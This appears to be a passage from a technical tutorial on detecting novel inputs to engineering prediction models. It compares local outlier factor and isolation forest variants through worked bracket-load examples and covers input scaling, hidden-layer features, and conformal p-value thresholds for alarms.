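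A new load of 8 stays with the loads of 4 and 12 until a cut falls between those two. If the cut is above 8, the new load goes left with the load of 4. All later cuts in that branch are below 4, so the new load follows the load of 4 to the end. If the cut is below 8, the new load follows the load of 12. The two cases are equally likely, and both training loads have an expected depth of 3.47, so the new load does too.

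The table shows the expected depths, the resulting scores with $c(10) \approx 3.86$, and the LOF values for $k=2$ from the previous section.

| Load (kN) | Expected depth | Isolation forest score | LOF, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 16 (training) | 3.03 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 15 (training) | 3.86 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 and 14 (training) | 4.12 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 3 and 13 (training) | 4.07 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
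| 4 and 12 (training) | 3.47 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| 8 (new) | 3.47 | 0.54 | 2.67 |
| 20 (new) | 3.03 | 0.58 | 3.00 |
| 100 (new) | 3.03 | 0.58 | 56.3 |

The isolation forest rates the load of 8, in the middle of the gap, as more normal than the training loads of 0 and 16. Any threshold that flags 8 also flags four of the ten training loads, and any that flags 100 also flags the training load of 16, which the engineer simulated. LOF with $k=2$ gives all three new loads higher anomaly scores than every training load, but it loses this advantage at larger $k$.

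A wider gap does not solve the problem. For two groups of five evenly spaced loads, the formula gives the middle of the gap a greater expected depth than the outermost loads, however wide the gap is. If the two groups were 1,000 kilonewtons apart instead of 8, a new load midway between them would have an expected depth of 3.087, compared with 3.083 for the outermost training loads.

An isolation forest avoids one of LOF's faults. After three identical runs at 30 kilonewtons were added to the ten loads, LOF gave a new load of 30.01 kilonewtons a score of about 100 million. The forest gives it the same score as a load of 30, because 30 is now the largest load in the data.

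These weaknesses can be hard to notice in a standard benchmark. If the ten training loads are the normal cases and the load of 100 is the only abnormal one, its score is higher than eight of the normal scores and equal to the other two, so the AUROC is 0.9. The detector achieves this respectable AUROC even though it cannot distinguish 100 kilonewtons from 16. If the load of 8 is the only abnormal case instead, the AUROC is 0.7.

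### Finding outliers already in the data

Isolation forest has stronger guarantees for outlier detection, its original task. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) derives an expression for the score with infinitely many trees and proves that the method detects geometrically isolated points within a finite sample. Zheng and colleagues worked out how isolated a point in one dimension has to be to be detected, and compared isolation forest with a simple alternative, the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours.

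Their conditions depend on how evenly the normal points are spaced. Let $U$ and $L$ be the largest and smallest gaps between adjacent normal points, and let $\kappa = U/L$ and $\delta = U - L$. Let $n_0$ be the number of normal points and $n_1$ the number of outliers in a cluster.

| Outlier | Gap that isolation forest needs | Gap that k-nearest-neighbour distance needs |
|---|---|---|
| One point beyond the edge | more than $U\kappa$ | more than $U + (k-1)\delta/2$ |
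| One point in the middle | grows like $\sqrt{n_0\kappa}$, on both sides | grows like $k\delta$, on both sides |
| A cluster beyond the edge | grows like $n_1^2\kappa$ | grows like $k\delta$, for $k$ well above $n_1$ and well below $n_0$ |

The conditions in the first row guarantee that the lone point gets the most unusual score. With a smaller gap, the detector fails for some arrangements of the normal points but not others. For example, if 100 loads have adjacent gaps ranging from 0.1 to 2 kilonewtons, then $\kappa = 20$, and isolation forest is certain to rank a lone load beyond the edge first if it is more than 40 kilonewtons away. The distance score needs only 5.8 kilonewtons with $k=5$, but 48.6 with $k=50$. The distance score can therefore be much more sensitive, but only if the engineer chooses $k$ well. Isolation forest has no such setting, which Zheng and colleagues consider its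 main advantage.

A lone outlier between two groups of training runs is harder for an isolation forest to detect. Suppose the bracket data had an eleventh training run, at 8 kilonewtons. Its expected depth would be 3.27, deeper than the 3.19 of the outermost loads, so the forest would not rank it as the most anomalous. For it to rank first, the gap on each side would have to be about 4.3 kilonewtons instead of 4. With 100 evenly spaced loads in each group instead of five, the gap would have to be about 15 kilonewtons. Ranking by average distance to the two nearest neighbours would put the lone run first with a gap of just over 1.5 kilonewtons, whatever the size of the groups.

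When every tree uses all the data, tripling the number of faulty runs at the edge multiplies the gap that an isolation forest needs by about nine (last row of the table). Subsampling reduces this problem by leaving fewer faulty runs in each tree.

No comparable formula exists for several variables. Zheng and colleagues showed with four points in two dimensions that averaging the depths for each variable separately gives the wrong answer, although the error in their example was only 1/288 of a cut. The routing argument still applies, because every cut on a variable lies within that variable's training range. Moving an input further outside the range therefore never changes its score. However, an input that is extreme in several variables at once can score higher than any training point, because a cut on any of those variables may isolate it.

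### New combinations of familiar values

With two or more variables, an input can be novel even if each of its values is similar to values in the training data. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* gives an example with 12 training points in two groups. In one group, the first variable is between 15 and 35 and the second between 85 and 100. In the other, the first is between 90 and 105 and the second between 10 and 30. The new point [25, 20] has low values for both variables, and no training point is close to it.

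The first cut in the example tree is at 72.63 on the second variable. The new point's second value is 20, so it goes into the branch with the second group. The next cut in that branch, at 103.08 on the first variable, isolates the training point [105, 20] at depth 2 and leaves the new point with five training points whose first values are between 90 and 95. The remaining cuts separate those five from each other, and the new point ends up with [90, 20] at depth 5. In this tree, the new point therefore counts as much more normal than the training point [105, 20].

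The result also holds on average over all possible trees. The paper lists the probability of each depth, which gives an expected depth of about 4.3 for the new point and an average of about 4.1 for the training points. A forest of any size would therefore score the new point as slightly more normal than a typical training point.

Hariri and colleagues had found the same fault by mapping scores across a plane. They trained a forest on two round clusters centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0), and found two "ghost" clusters of low scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. Each cut is parallel to an axis, so a cut through a real cluster continues across the empty space beside it. The ghosts appear where the cuts from the two clusters cross. If the training data came from an engine running at low speed with high torque and at high speed with low torque, one ghost would be at high speed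 with high torque, which could overload the engine.

Even a single round cluster produces bands of low anomaly scores along both axes. If the cluster is centred at the origin, points near (4, 0) and (3, 3) are at similar distances from its centre, but many more cuts pass through the area around (4, 0), so points there get lower scores. In an engineering data set, an input with one variable far from its usual value can therefore score differently from an input with two variables moderately far from theirs, even when both inputs are at similar distances from the centre of the data.

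### Cuts at random angles

Hariri and colleagues removed the bands and ghosts by letting cuts run at any angle. Their extended isolation forest picks a random direction $\vec n$ and a random point $\vec p$ within the range of the data in the branch, and sends an input $\vec x$ to the left if

$$(\vec x - \vec p)\cdot \vec n \le 0.$$

The rest of the method, including the score, stays the same. A slanting cut can also pass through an empty corner of the data's range, creating a region with no training points. A new input that lands there stops early. In an ordinary isolation forest, every final region contains at least one training point.

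They trained both versions on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. The AUROC rose from 0.869 with the original version to 0.999 with the extended version for the two clusters, and from 0.809 to 0.924 for points scattered around a sine curve. They chose these examples to expose the fault, and the gains on real benchmark data were smaller, from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite data and from 0.859 to 0.862 on mammography data. The extended version took about the same computing time. *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (2024), a software package that Cortes maintains, includes both versions.

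Scores still level off far from the data when the cuts are slanted. Hariri and colleagues found this in the average scores of all the versions they tested. Far enough away, which side of a cut an input falls on depends only on its direction from the data, so moving it further in that direction does not change its score. The ten bracket loads have a single variable, so there is no angle to choose and their results stay exactly the same.

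Unlike the original, the extended version also needs scaled inputs, as LOF does. Converting a load from kilonewtons to newtons has no effect on an ordinary isolation forest, because each cut uses one variable and its own range. A slanting cut adds variables together, so the one with the largest numbers dominates. A more recent variant, *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026), makes some cut directions more likely than others. Cuts that are mostly perpendicular to a variable's axis isolate unusual values of that variable sooner, so an engineer could use them to give a variable more weight, but someone must first decide which variables are important.

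### Cuts outside the training data

The other remedies build trees that include regions with no training data. *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* proposes a version of the half-space tree, an earlier method for data streams. The engineer first sets a range for each variable that covers every possible input. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a variable at random and cuts its current range in half, stopping when a region contains at most one training point. The training data determine when the cutting stops but not where the cuts fall, so branches that lead to empty regions end at shallow depths. In the paper's example tree, the new point [25, 20] stops at depth 2 and the training point [105, 20] at depth 4, so the new point correctly appears more anomalous.

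That evidence comes from one set of 12 points, and the result can depend on the chosen range. If the engineer sets the bracket's range to 0 to 100 kilonewtons, a new load of 100 stops at depth 1. A load of 20 stops at depth 4, one level shallower than the training load of 16. A load of 8 shares a region with the training load of 12, so the two look equally normal. With a range of 0 to 1,000, the loads of 20 and 16 also share a region and look equally normal. With only one variable, every tree makes the same cuts, so adding trees does not help.

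Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Forest*, identified the same weakness while looking for malicious network activity with training data that contained only normal examples. Liu, Ting and Zhou had claimed that isolation forest works well in that setting. Sternby and colleagues pointed out that the method gives an extreme input a high score only if some training point is extreme in the same way. The first cut has a 1/16 chance of isolating any new load above 16, whether it is 17 or 1,000. That chance is the gap between the two highest training loads divided by the full range.

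Isolation forest ignores any variable that is constant in the training data, because there is no range of values to cut. If every bracket simulation used the same temperature, a new input at a very different temperature would get the same score as an otherwise identical input at the usual temperature. The predictive model could be badly wrong at the new temperature, since it has no examples of how temperature affects stress.

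Their algorithm first divides the training points into small groups, then makes cuts outside the range of each group to create empty regions. New inputs that land in an empty region near the top of a tree get a high score. In tests on 14 public data sets, with only normal examples in training, the algorithm outperformed isolation forest overall. It needs an outer limit for the cuts, typically one standard deviation beyond the training range. For the bracket, that limit is about 22 kilonewtons, and all loads above it get the same score.

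Cortes tested a simpler change from earlier work, a range penalty, which keeps the same trees but counts the cuts differently. At each cut, the algorithm takes the range of the training points in that branch and extends it on both sides by the width of the range. If the new input is outside the extended range, the cut does not count towards the input's depth. For the bracket, the first extended range is −16 to 32 kilonewtons. A load of 100 kilonewtons is outside this range and all the later ones, so its depth is zero and its score is 1.

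The penalty also corrects the other two scores. The expected depth falls from 3.03 to 1.94 for the load of 20, and from 3.47 to 2.44 for the load of 8. The outermost training loads stay at 3.03 because no training load is outside the range of its own branch. All three new loads now score higher than every training load. Small departures still go undetected. For example, a load of 17 scores the same as a load of 16 because it is never outside an extended range.

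In Cortes's tests on 17 public data sets, the penalty made almost no difference. The average AUROC was 0.791 both with and without it. But he scored the same data he had used for fitting, where few points can be far outside a tree's range. The result is therefore weak evidence about new inputs, where the penalty matters most.

Cortes was mainly interested in another limitation, that depth ignores how much empty space a cut removes. If a cut halfway along the range separates 1 per cent of the points from the rest, half the range contains only those points. They are more unusual than the same number of points cut off in the last 1 per cent of the range, but both cuts add one to the depth. The best of his alternative scores, which accounts for the space, raised the average AUROC only to 0.798. It raised the AUROC on satellite data from 0.705 to 0.815 but lowered it on forest-cover data from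 0.868 to 0.709, so an engineer would have to test it on the application's own data.

Engineers who use a standard isolation forest can partly correct this weakness by also flagging any input with a variable outside its training range. This catches the loads of 20 and 100, as well as any change in a variable that was constant during training. It does not catch the load of 8 or the point [25, 20], because their values are all within range. The distance to the nearest training run helps with those, as it does with LOF, provided the engineer has chosen and scaled the variables sensibly.

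## Which variables the detector should look at

LOF and isolation forest can detect novelty only in the variables an engineer gives them. A detector fitted only to bracket loads gives a load of 3 kilonewtons the same score whether the bracket is steel or plastic. The engineer can fit the detector to the predictive model's raw inputs or to features calculated from them. If the model is a neural network, the engineer can also use its outputs and the values it computes internally.

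### Units and scaling

Suppose the brackets vary in thickness as well as load. The five training runs from 0 to 4 kilonewtons used brackets 10 millimetres thick, and the five from 12 to 16 kilonewtons used brackets 30 millimetres thick. A new design puts 12.5 kilonewtons on a 10-millimetre bracket. That is more than three times the highest load on any 10-millimetre bracket in the training data, so the detector should flag it. Whether LOF flags it depends on the unit used for thickness.

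| Unit of thickness | Two nearest training runs | Distances | LOF, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 12 and 13 kN, both 30 mm thick | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Millimetres | 4 and 3 kN, both 10 mm thick | 8.5 and 9.5 | 6.0 |

When thickness is measured in metres, thin and thick brackets differ by 0.02, which adds almost nothing to a distance in which a load difference of 1 kilonewton counts as 1. LOF therefore compares the new design with thick brackets under similar loads and classifies it as normal. In millimetres the same difference in thickness is 20, which is larger than any difference in load, so the runs nearest to the new design are those for thin brackets.

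The usual remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. The new design then scores 6.0 in either unit. But standardising also stretches any variable that the engineer barely varied. If the temperature in the training runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a new run one degree warmer would be 10 units away. A single bad value can instead shrink a variable. If someone had entered the thickness in the 16-kilonewton run as 30,000 millimetres, the standard deviation would be so large that real differences in thickness would almost vanish, and the new design would score 1.0 again. Engineers who know roughly how much each variable affects the result can set the scales from that knowledge instead.

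An isolation forest needs no such decision, because a random cut between 0.010 and 0.030 metres is the same as one between 10 and 30 millimetres. Its scores would be affected only by a change that alters the relative widths of the gaps, such as taking logarithms. The forest still fails to flag the new design, which is another unfamiliar combination of familiar values. The design's expected depth is 3.34 in either unit, compared with 3.07 for the training runs at 0 and 16 kilonewtons, so it counts as more normal than both.

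### Features, correlated inputs and categories

An engineered feature can turn an unfamiliar combination of inputs into a single unfamiliar value. When a flat bracket bends, its stress is roughly proportional to the load divided by the square of the thickness. The largest value of this ratio in the training runs is 0.040 kilonewtons per square millimetre, and the new design's is 0.125, so even a simple range check on the ratio would flag the design.

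A combined feature discards information. A load of 100 kilonewtons on a bracket 50 millimetres thick also gives a ratio of 0.040, the same as a training run, although both the load and the thickness are far outside the training data. It is safer to keep the original variables alongside the feature, or at least to keep checking their ranges.

Differences between strongly correlated inputs make useful features too. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same pipe have a correlation of 0.99, and in a new input one reads a standard deviation above its average and the other a standard deviation below. Each reading is ordinary, but the difference between them is 14 standard deviations from its average, probably because one sensor has failed. An isolation forest may never isolate this input by cutting on the separate readings, but it can by cutting on the difference.

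Correlated inputs also give extra weight to whatever they measure. If ten sensors measure the pipe's temperature and one gauge measures its pressure, a change in temperature adds ten times as much to LOF's squared distance as an equal standardised change in pressure. The engineer can choose these weights by replacing the ten readings with their average and each sensor's deviation from it.

Categories such as material need a numerical code before either algorithm can use them. Coding steel as 1, aluminium as 2 and titanium as 3 puts steel twice as far from titanium as from aluminium, for no physical reason. Most engineers would instead use three columns, one per material, with a 1 in the matching column and 0 in the others. Any two materials are then $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. But a new alloy with no column of its own may get three zeros, which puts it only 1 from steel, so LOF would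 treat it as more like steel than aluminium is. Checking each category against a list of known values before running the detector avoids this.

### Irrelevant variables and many dimensions

Despite these difficulties, including every available variable is risky because variables unrelated to the prediction dilute the score. Suppose one relevant variable has an unusual value, 4 standard deviations from its average. Using that variable alone, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the new input to a training point is 2.9 times the typical distance between two training points. With all variables standardised, adding 50 irrelevant, independent ones reduces this ratio to 1.07.

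Dilution affects the isolation forest because the forest picks the variable for each cut at random. With 51 variables, only one of them relevant, each cut has a 1 in 51 chance of using the relevant one. A path of eight cuts, the usual maximum, has about a 15 per cent chance of using it at least once. On average, then, the unusual value has no direct effect on the point's depth in at least 85 of 100 trees.

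Distances also become less informative as the number of variables, $d$, grows. If the variables are independent, standardised and bell-shaped, the squared distance between two random inputs has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. The spread relative to the mean is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

The figure is 100 per cent with 2 variables and 10 per cent with 200. With 2 variables, an input at the centre of 1,000 training points is typically about 0.04 from the nearest point and 3.8 from the farthest. With 100 variables, those distances are about 7.8 and 12.3. The nearest neighbours are then hardly nearer than the other points, and LOF scores move closer to 1.

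A detector can still work with many variables. If a new input comes from conditions that shift all 100 variables by one standard deviation, its average squared distance to a training point rises from 200 to 300, an increase of about 3.5 times the usual spread, even though no single variable would reveal the shift. Real inputs are also usually correlated, so 100 measurements may vary in only a few independent ways. Variables do harm when they add variation without information about the change that matters, and the engineer has to judge which ones do this, often from few training runs per variable.

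### Hidden-layer values

Judgement of that kind is hard to apply to images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 raw inputs, and moving the object slightly to one side changes a large share of them. A neural network processes the image in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the last of them may have only a few hundred values. Training makes those values useful for the prediction, so a detector fitted to them avoids much of the irrelevant variation.

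Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks for safety-critical autonomous systems. They fitted either LOF or an isolation forest to the values in one or more hidden layers and ran the detector alongside the network as a monitor. They compared the two methods on accuracy, precision (the share of flagged inputs that were out-of-distribution), recall (the share of out-of-distribution inputs that were flagged), F1 (which combines precision and recall) and computing time in use. LOF was the more promising method on these measures. One possible reason is that classifiers often gather the hidden-layer values of each class into a separate cluster, and LOF works well when clusters differ in density.

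Later work suggests that the choice of layer matters as much as the choice of detector. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations* (2025) argues that middle layers are often more informative than the network's outputs. In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), using middle layers improved detection by 10.2 per cent on average with one scoring rule and by 4.3 per cent with another. In *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations*, Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues fitted both classification and regression networks with a different kind of detector, which draws a boundary around normal hidden-layer values. It was competitive with density-based and isolation-based methods, but no method was best in every setting.

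*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods, including LOF, on images with unfamiliar marks such as ink. Most methods detected a mark less well when its colour differed from that of the object the network had learned to examine. On photographs of skin, for example, black ink was harder to detect than red ink, which resembles the lesions. With the differing colours, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points (on a scale of 100) for methods based on hidden-layer features, and by 1.5 for methods that used the outputs or the last hidden layer.

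A smaller loss in performance is not enough reason to choose outputs. On colour charts that did not match the lesions, the best feature-based method still had an AUROC above 0.95, compared with about 0.77 for the best output-based method. More worryingly, on industrial images of metal nuts marked with ink, the AUROC of a detector based on nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.71 to 0.37, worse than random, when the colour did not match. That test had only 16 images with ink, so the exact figures are uncertain.

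### Outputs

A classifier's outputs are usually softmax values, one probability per class, adding up to 1. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted an isolation forest to the softmax values for images kept out of training. They expected the probabilities for familiar images to be clear-cut and form clusters, and those for unfamiliar images to fall between the clusters, where random cuts would isolate them quickly. The method requires no change to the network.

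Networks were trained on five image collections, and each was tested with images from six others. The table compares the isolation forest with the simplest alternative, which flags an image if the network's highest class probability is low.

| Training images | Network's error rate | AUROC, highest probability | AUROC, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 3% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
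| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 15% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Cassava leaves | 14% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Cars (196 models) | 34% | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Both methods had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the five collections. The forest helped most with cars, where the network was least accurate, and failed on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar CIFAR-100 images, the forest also accepted 94 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while the simple method accepted 50 per cent. The number of variables cannot fully explain this failure, because the cars network had almost twice as many outputs. Diers and Pigorsch also trained a supervised classifier on the same softmax values, using food photographs as examples of unfamiliar images, and its AUROC averaged 0.92.

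Running the detector on the predictive model's output is less useful when the model estimates a quantity. A network that predicts the stress in a bracket may have a single output. If it predicts 200 megapascals for a bracket that will reach 400, and 200 is a common value in the training data, a detector that uses only the output can't identify the error.

### What the hidden layers leave out

Hidden-layer values can similarly lose the evidence that an input is unusual. Suppose two bolts hold a bracket, and they carried equal loads in every training run. A network can then predict the highest bolt stress from the total load alone. A new input with 10 kilonewtons on one bolt and none on the other has the same total as 5 on each, so a hidden layer that keeps only the total has identical values for both. The real stress is twice the prediction, but no detector fitted to that layer can distinguish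 the two inputs. LOF fitted to the two separate loads can, because the unequal pair is far from the training data.

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) found signs of such losses in networks that predict the properties of materials from their crystal structure. They divided materials by rules such as whether they contained oxygen, trained the networks on the larger group and treated the smaller as unfamiliar. They fitted 15 detectors to the last hidden layer. Over 264 combinations of property, network and rule, the mean AUROC was 0.526 for LOF and 0.502 for isolation forest, and the highest for any detector was only 0.531.

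To find out whether the detectors or the hidden layers were at fault, the researchers trained simple classifiers on hidden-layer values labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. For refractive index and shear stiffness, these classifiers had a mean AUROC of about 0.60 and came close to 1 in some cases, so the layer contained evidence that the detectors missed. For the other three properties, the mean was between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than chance, even though the classifiers had correct labels to learn from. They stayed close to chance on these properties even when the two groups differed substantially in chemical composition, so the difference was present in the inputs but lost by the last layer. Resistance to compression, one of the three, depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it well without retaining information about which elements are present.

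A low AUROC here does not always mean the detector failed, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the network predicted the unfamiliar materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. Setting aside the inputs with the highest LOF or isolation forest scores also removed large errors more often than setting aside inputs at random. Yu and colleagues did not fit their detectors to the compositions themselves, so their results do not show that raw inputs would have worked better.

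Conversely, a detector fitted to the raw inputs may flag changes that don't make the prediction worse. If the bracket data include paint thickness, which has no effect on stress, the detector may flag a new paint. A detector fitted to the hidden layer probably would not, if the network has learned to ignore paint thickness. But the network may also ignore the split of load between the bolts, since neither variable helped it during training. An engineer needs to know the bracket to tell that it is safe to ignore the paint but not the load split. An engineer who is unsure can run both detectors and act on a flag from either, though this will produce more false alarms. If each flags 5 per cent of normal inputs, the pair will flag between 5 and 10 per cent.

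## Turning a score into an alarm

A novelty score ranks inputs, but the engineer still has to decide how high a score must be before the fallback replaces the model's prediction. The score alone is not enough to set that threshold, because it is calculated without the predictions or the true answers and so is not a probability of error. An isolation forest score is easy to misread as a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. The score of 0.58 for the 16-kilonewton bracket load means only that random cuts isolate that load a little sooner than average, and a LOF of 3 is a ratio of densities.

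The same score can also mean different things on different data. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) points this out and proposes converting scores such as LOF into probabilities, using distances the detector has already computed. Each is the probability that an input is an outlier, and the model's prediction for an outlier may still be accurate. The conversion preserves the ranking of the inputs, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

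### Default cut-offs and the contamination setting

Software that labels inputs as normal or unusual needs a threshold, and many engineers accept the default. By default, scikit-learn flags Isolation Forest scores above 0.5 and LOF scores above 1.5. The library reverses the sign of both scores, so the thresholds appear as −0.5 and −1.5, and a lower number means a more unusual input. Anyone setting a threshold by hand has to check the direction first.

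A point of average depth gets an isolation forest score of 0.5, so many normal inputs can score higher. In the earlier bracket example, a cut-off of 0.5 flags the new loads of 8, 20 and 100, but also the training loads of 0, 4, 12 and 16. The training loads of 1 and 15 score almost exactly 0.5, so whether a particular forest flagged them would depend on its random cuts.

The LOF cut-off does better on this example, but only for some values of $k$. With $k=2$ it flags all three new loads and no training load. With $k=4$ it misses the load of 8, which scores 1.44, and with $k=5$ it also misses the load of 20.

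The alternative in scikit-learn is the contamination setting, which is the engineer's estimate of the share of outliers in the training data. It must be above 0 and no more than 0.5, and before version 0.22 the default was 0.1. The software sets the cut-off to flag that share of the training data, even if nothing is wrong with them. If an engineer sets 0.1 for 10,000 correct simulation runs, the software flags about 1,000 of them. If 300 of the 10,000 runs are faulty and the engineer sets 0.01, the software flags about 100 runs and misses at least 200 of the faulty ones. The flagged share matches the estimate in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to check the estimate.

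When the training data are clean, a contamination of 0.05 should limit unnecessary flags to about 5 per cent of similar new inputs. The figure is approximate because the software sets the cut-off from the inputs it used to fit the detector, rather than from new ones.

### Setting the threshold from calibration data

A better way to set the threshold is to use calibration data, which are normal inputs kept out of fitting. The engineer can then choose a false-flag rate, which is the share of normal inputs that get flagged. An input counts as normal if it comes from the same process as the calibration data. Its prediction can still be outside the error limit, so a false flag is not always a false alarm. The choice of rate depends on how many flagged inputs the fallback can handle. A team that makes 500 predictions a day and has time for ten unnecessary simulations might choose 2 per cent.

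Suppose the engineer has 199 calibration inputs and accepts a false-flag rate of 5 per cent. The threshold is then the tenth-highest calibration score, and the detector flags any new input that scores higher. If the new input is normal, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10/200, or 5 per cent, and ties can only lower that chance.

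The conformal p-value applies the same reasoning to every possible rate at once. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed its properties in detail. For a new input with novelty score $s$ and $n$ calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at least as high as $s$. If six of 199 calibration scores are at least as high, $p = 7/200 = 0.035$. Flagging every input with $p \le 0.05$ is the same rule as the threshold above.

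A p-value of 0.035 means that a normal input would get a p-value this low at most 3.5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the input has a 3.5 per cent chance of being normal, or that its prediction has a 96.5 per cent chance of being wrong.

With 199 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005, which a new input gets when it scores above all of them. A false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent therefore needs at least 999 calibration inputs. The detector must also stay fixed while it scores the calibration and new inputs, as LOF does in novelty mode.

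### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the share of normal inputs the detector flags, but does not cover the share of novelties it catches. A detector that scored inputs at random would satisfy the guarantee while flagging 5 per cent of normal inputs and only 5 per cent of novelties.

An isolation forest can fail in a similar way on the bracket. Suppose 12 of the 199 calibration loads are above the highest training load. The forest gives all of them the same score as a load of 100 kilonewtons, so calibration cannot separate them from it. The p-value for the load of 100 is then at least 13/200, or 0.065, so a check set to a false-flag rate of 5 per cent does not flag it.

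The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, as Bates and colleagues stress. Someone who collects one set and uses it for years needs to know how far that set might be from the average. For scores without ties, the actual false-flag rate follows a known distribution,

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor,$$

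where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate and the brackets mean rounding down. With 199 inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the distribution is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one engineer in fifteen would end up with a real rate above 7.5 per cent. With 1,999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points. Low rates need more data, because the relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$.

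Bates and colleagues also give a correction for engineers who want more assurance about their own calibration set. It raises the p-values enough to make them valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90 per cent. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one version raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible value, 0.001, to 0.0046. With these higher p-values, the detector catches fewer novelties.

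### When conditions change

The argument from ranks depends on exchangeability. If the new input is normal, every ordering of the 200 inputs, including the new one, must be equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging process meet this condition, but engineering data often don't.

A false-flag rate set at 5 per cent may not hold when conditions differ from those during calibration. If a sensor takes one reading a second, 199 consecutive calibration readings cover little more than three minutes, probably at almost the same temperature. On a warmer afternoon, the detector might flag nearly every reading. As a bearing loosens, its vibration grows, and the false-flag rate can climb a little each month. A new fuel or product can change the rate overnight. When a model replaces a simulation, the calibration runs may cover the whole design range while an optimiser requests predictions in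 one corner of it. The detector may then flag more predictions than the chosen rate implies, though some of the extra flags may be useful because the predictive model may also have little training data there.

Splitting a time series at random can make calibration readings look more familiar than next week's readings will, because most of them have training readings from a second before or after. Holding out whole days or test runs for calibration gives more realistic scores. However, 199 readings from four days contain much less information than 199 independent ones.

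If the mix of operating conditions changes but the inputs within each condition still look the same, the engineer can reweight the calibration data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package, nonconform, that includes this method. Each calibration input is weighted by its condition's current share of operation divided by that condition's share during calibration. If full power has gone from 10 to 50 per cent of operation, each full-power input counts as 5 and every other input as 5/9. The engineer usually has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. Reweighting also can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration data.

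For time series, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) develops a weighted threshold meant to keep the alarm rate close to its target when the data are not exchangeable.

An engineer can also use the p-values to detect a change in conditions. They are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for normal inputs, but usually become uneven after a change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this unevenness as a signal of drift, but warns that the signal fades if new observations are continually added to the reference data, because later inputs are then increasingly compared with data from the new conditions.

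Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one way to combine evidence from successive p-values. A running product starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the multiplier is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, so a p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, a higher one reduces it and a lower one increases it. Six consecutive p-values of 0.04 raise it from 1 to 244. If conditions have not changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. This limit requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones, which reusing one fixed calibration set does not strictly ensure. An alarm at such a threshold is a reason to check the sensors, collect new calibration data or retrain the predictive model.

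### False flags over many checks

Even when a detector's false-alarm rate really is 5 per cent, it can produce more flags than people can investigate. Suppose it checks 1,000 inputs, of which five are novel, and catches all five. It also flags about 50 of the 995 normal inputs, so roughly nine flags in ten are false. People who investigate such flags soon learn to ignore them. A threshold strict enough to prevent this may miss some of the novel inputs.

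The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on a batch of inputs. The engineer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate. Suppose ten designs have p-values of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.045, 0.08 and five values above 0.1, and the target is 10 per cent. The first five limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is below its limit and all the later ones are above theirs, so the procedure flags three designs. A plain 5 per cent rule would flag four.

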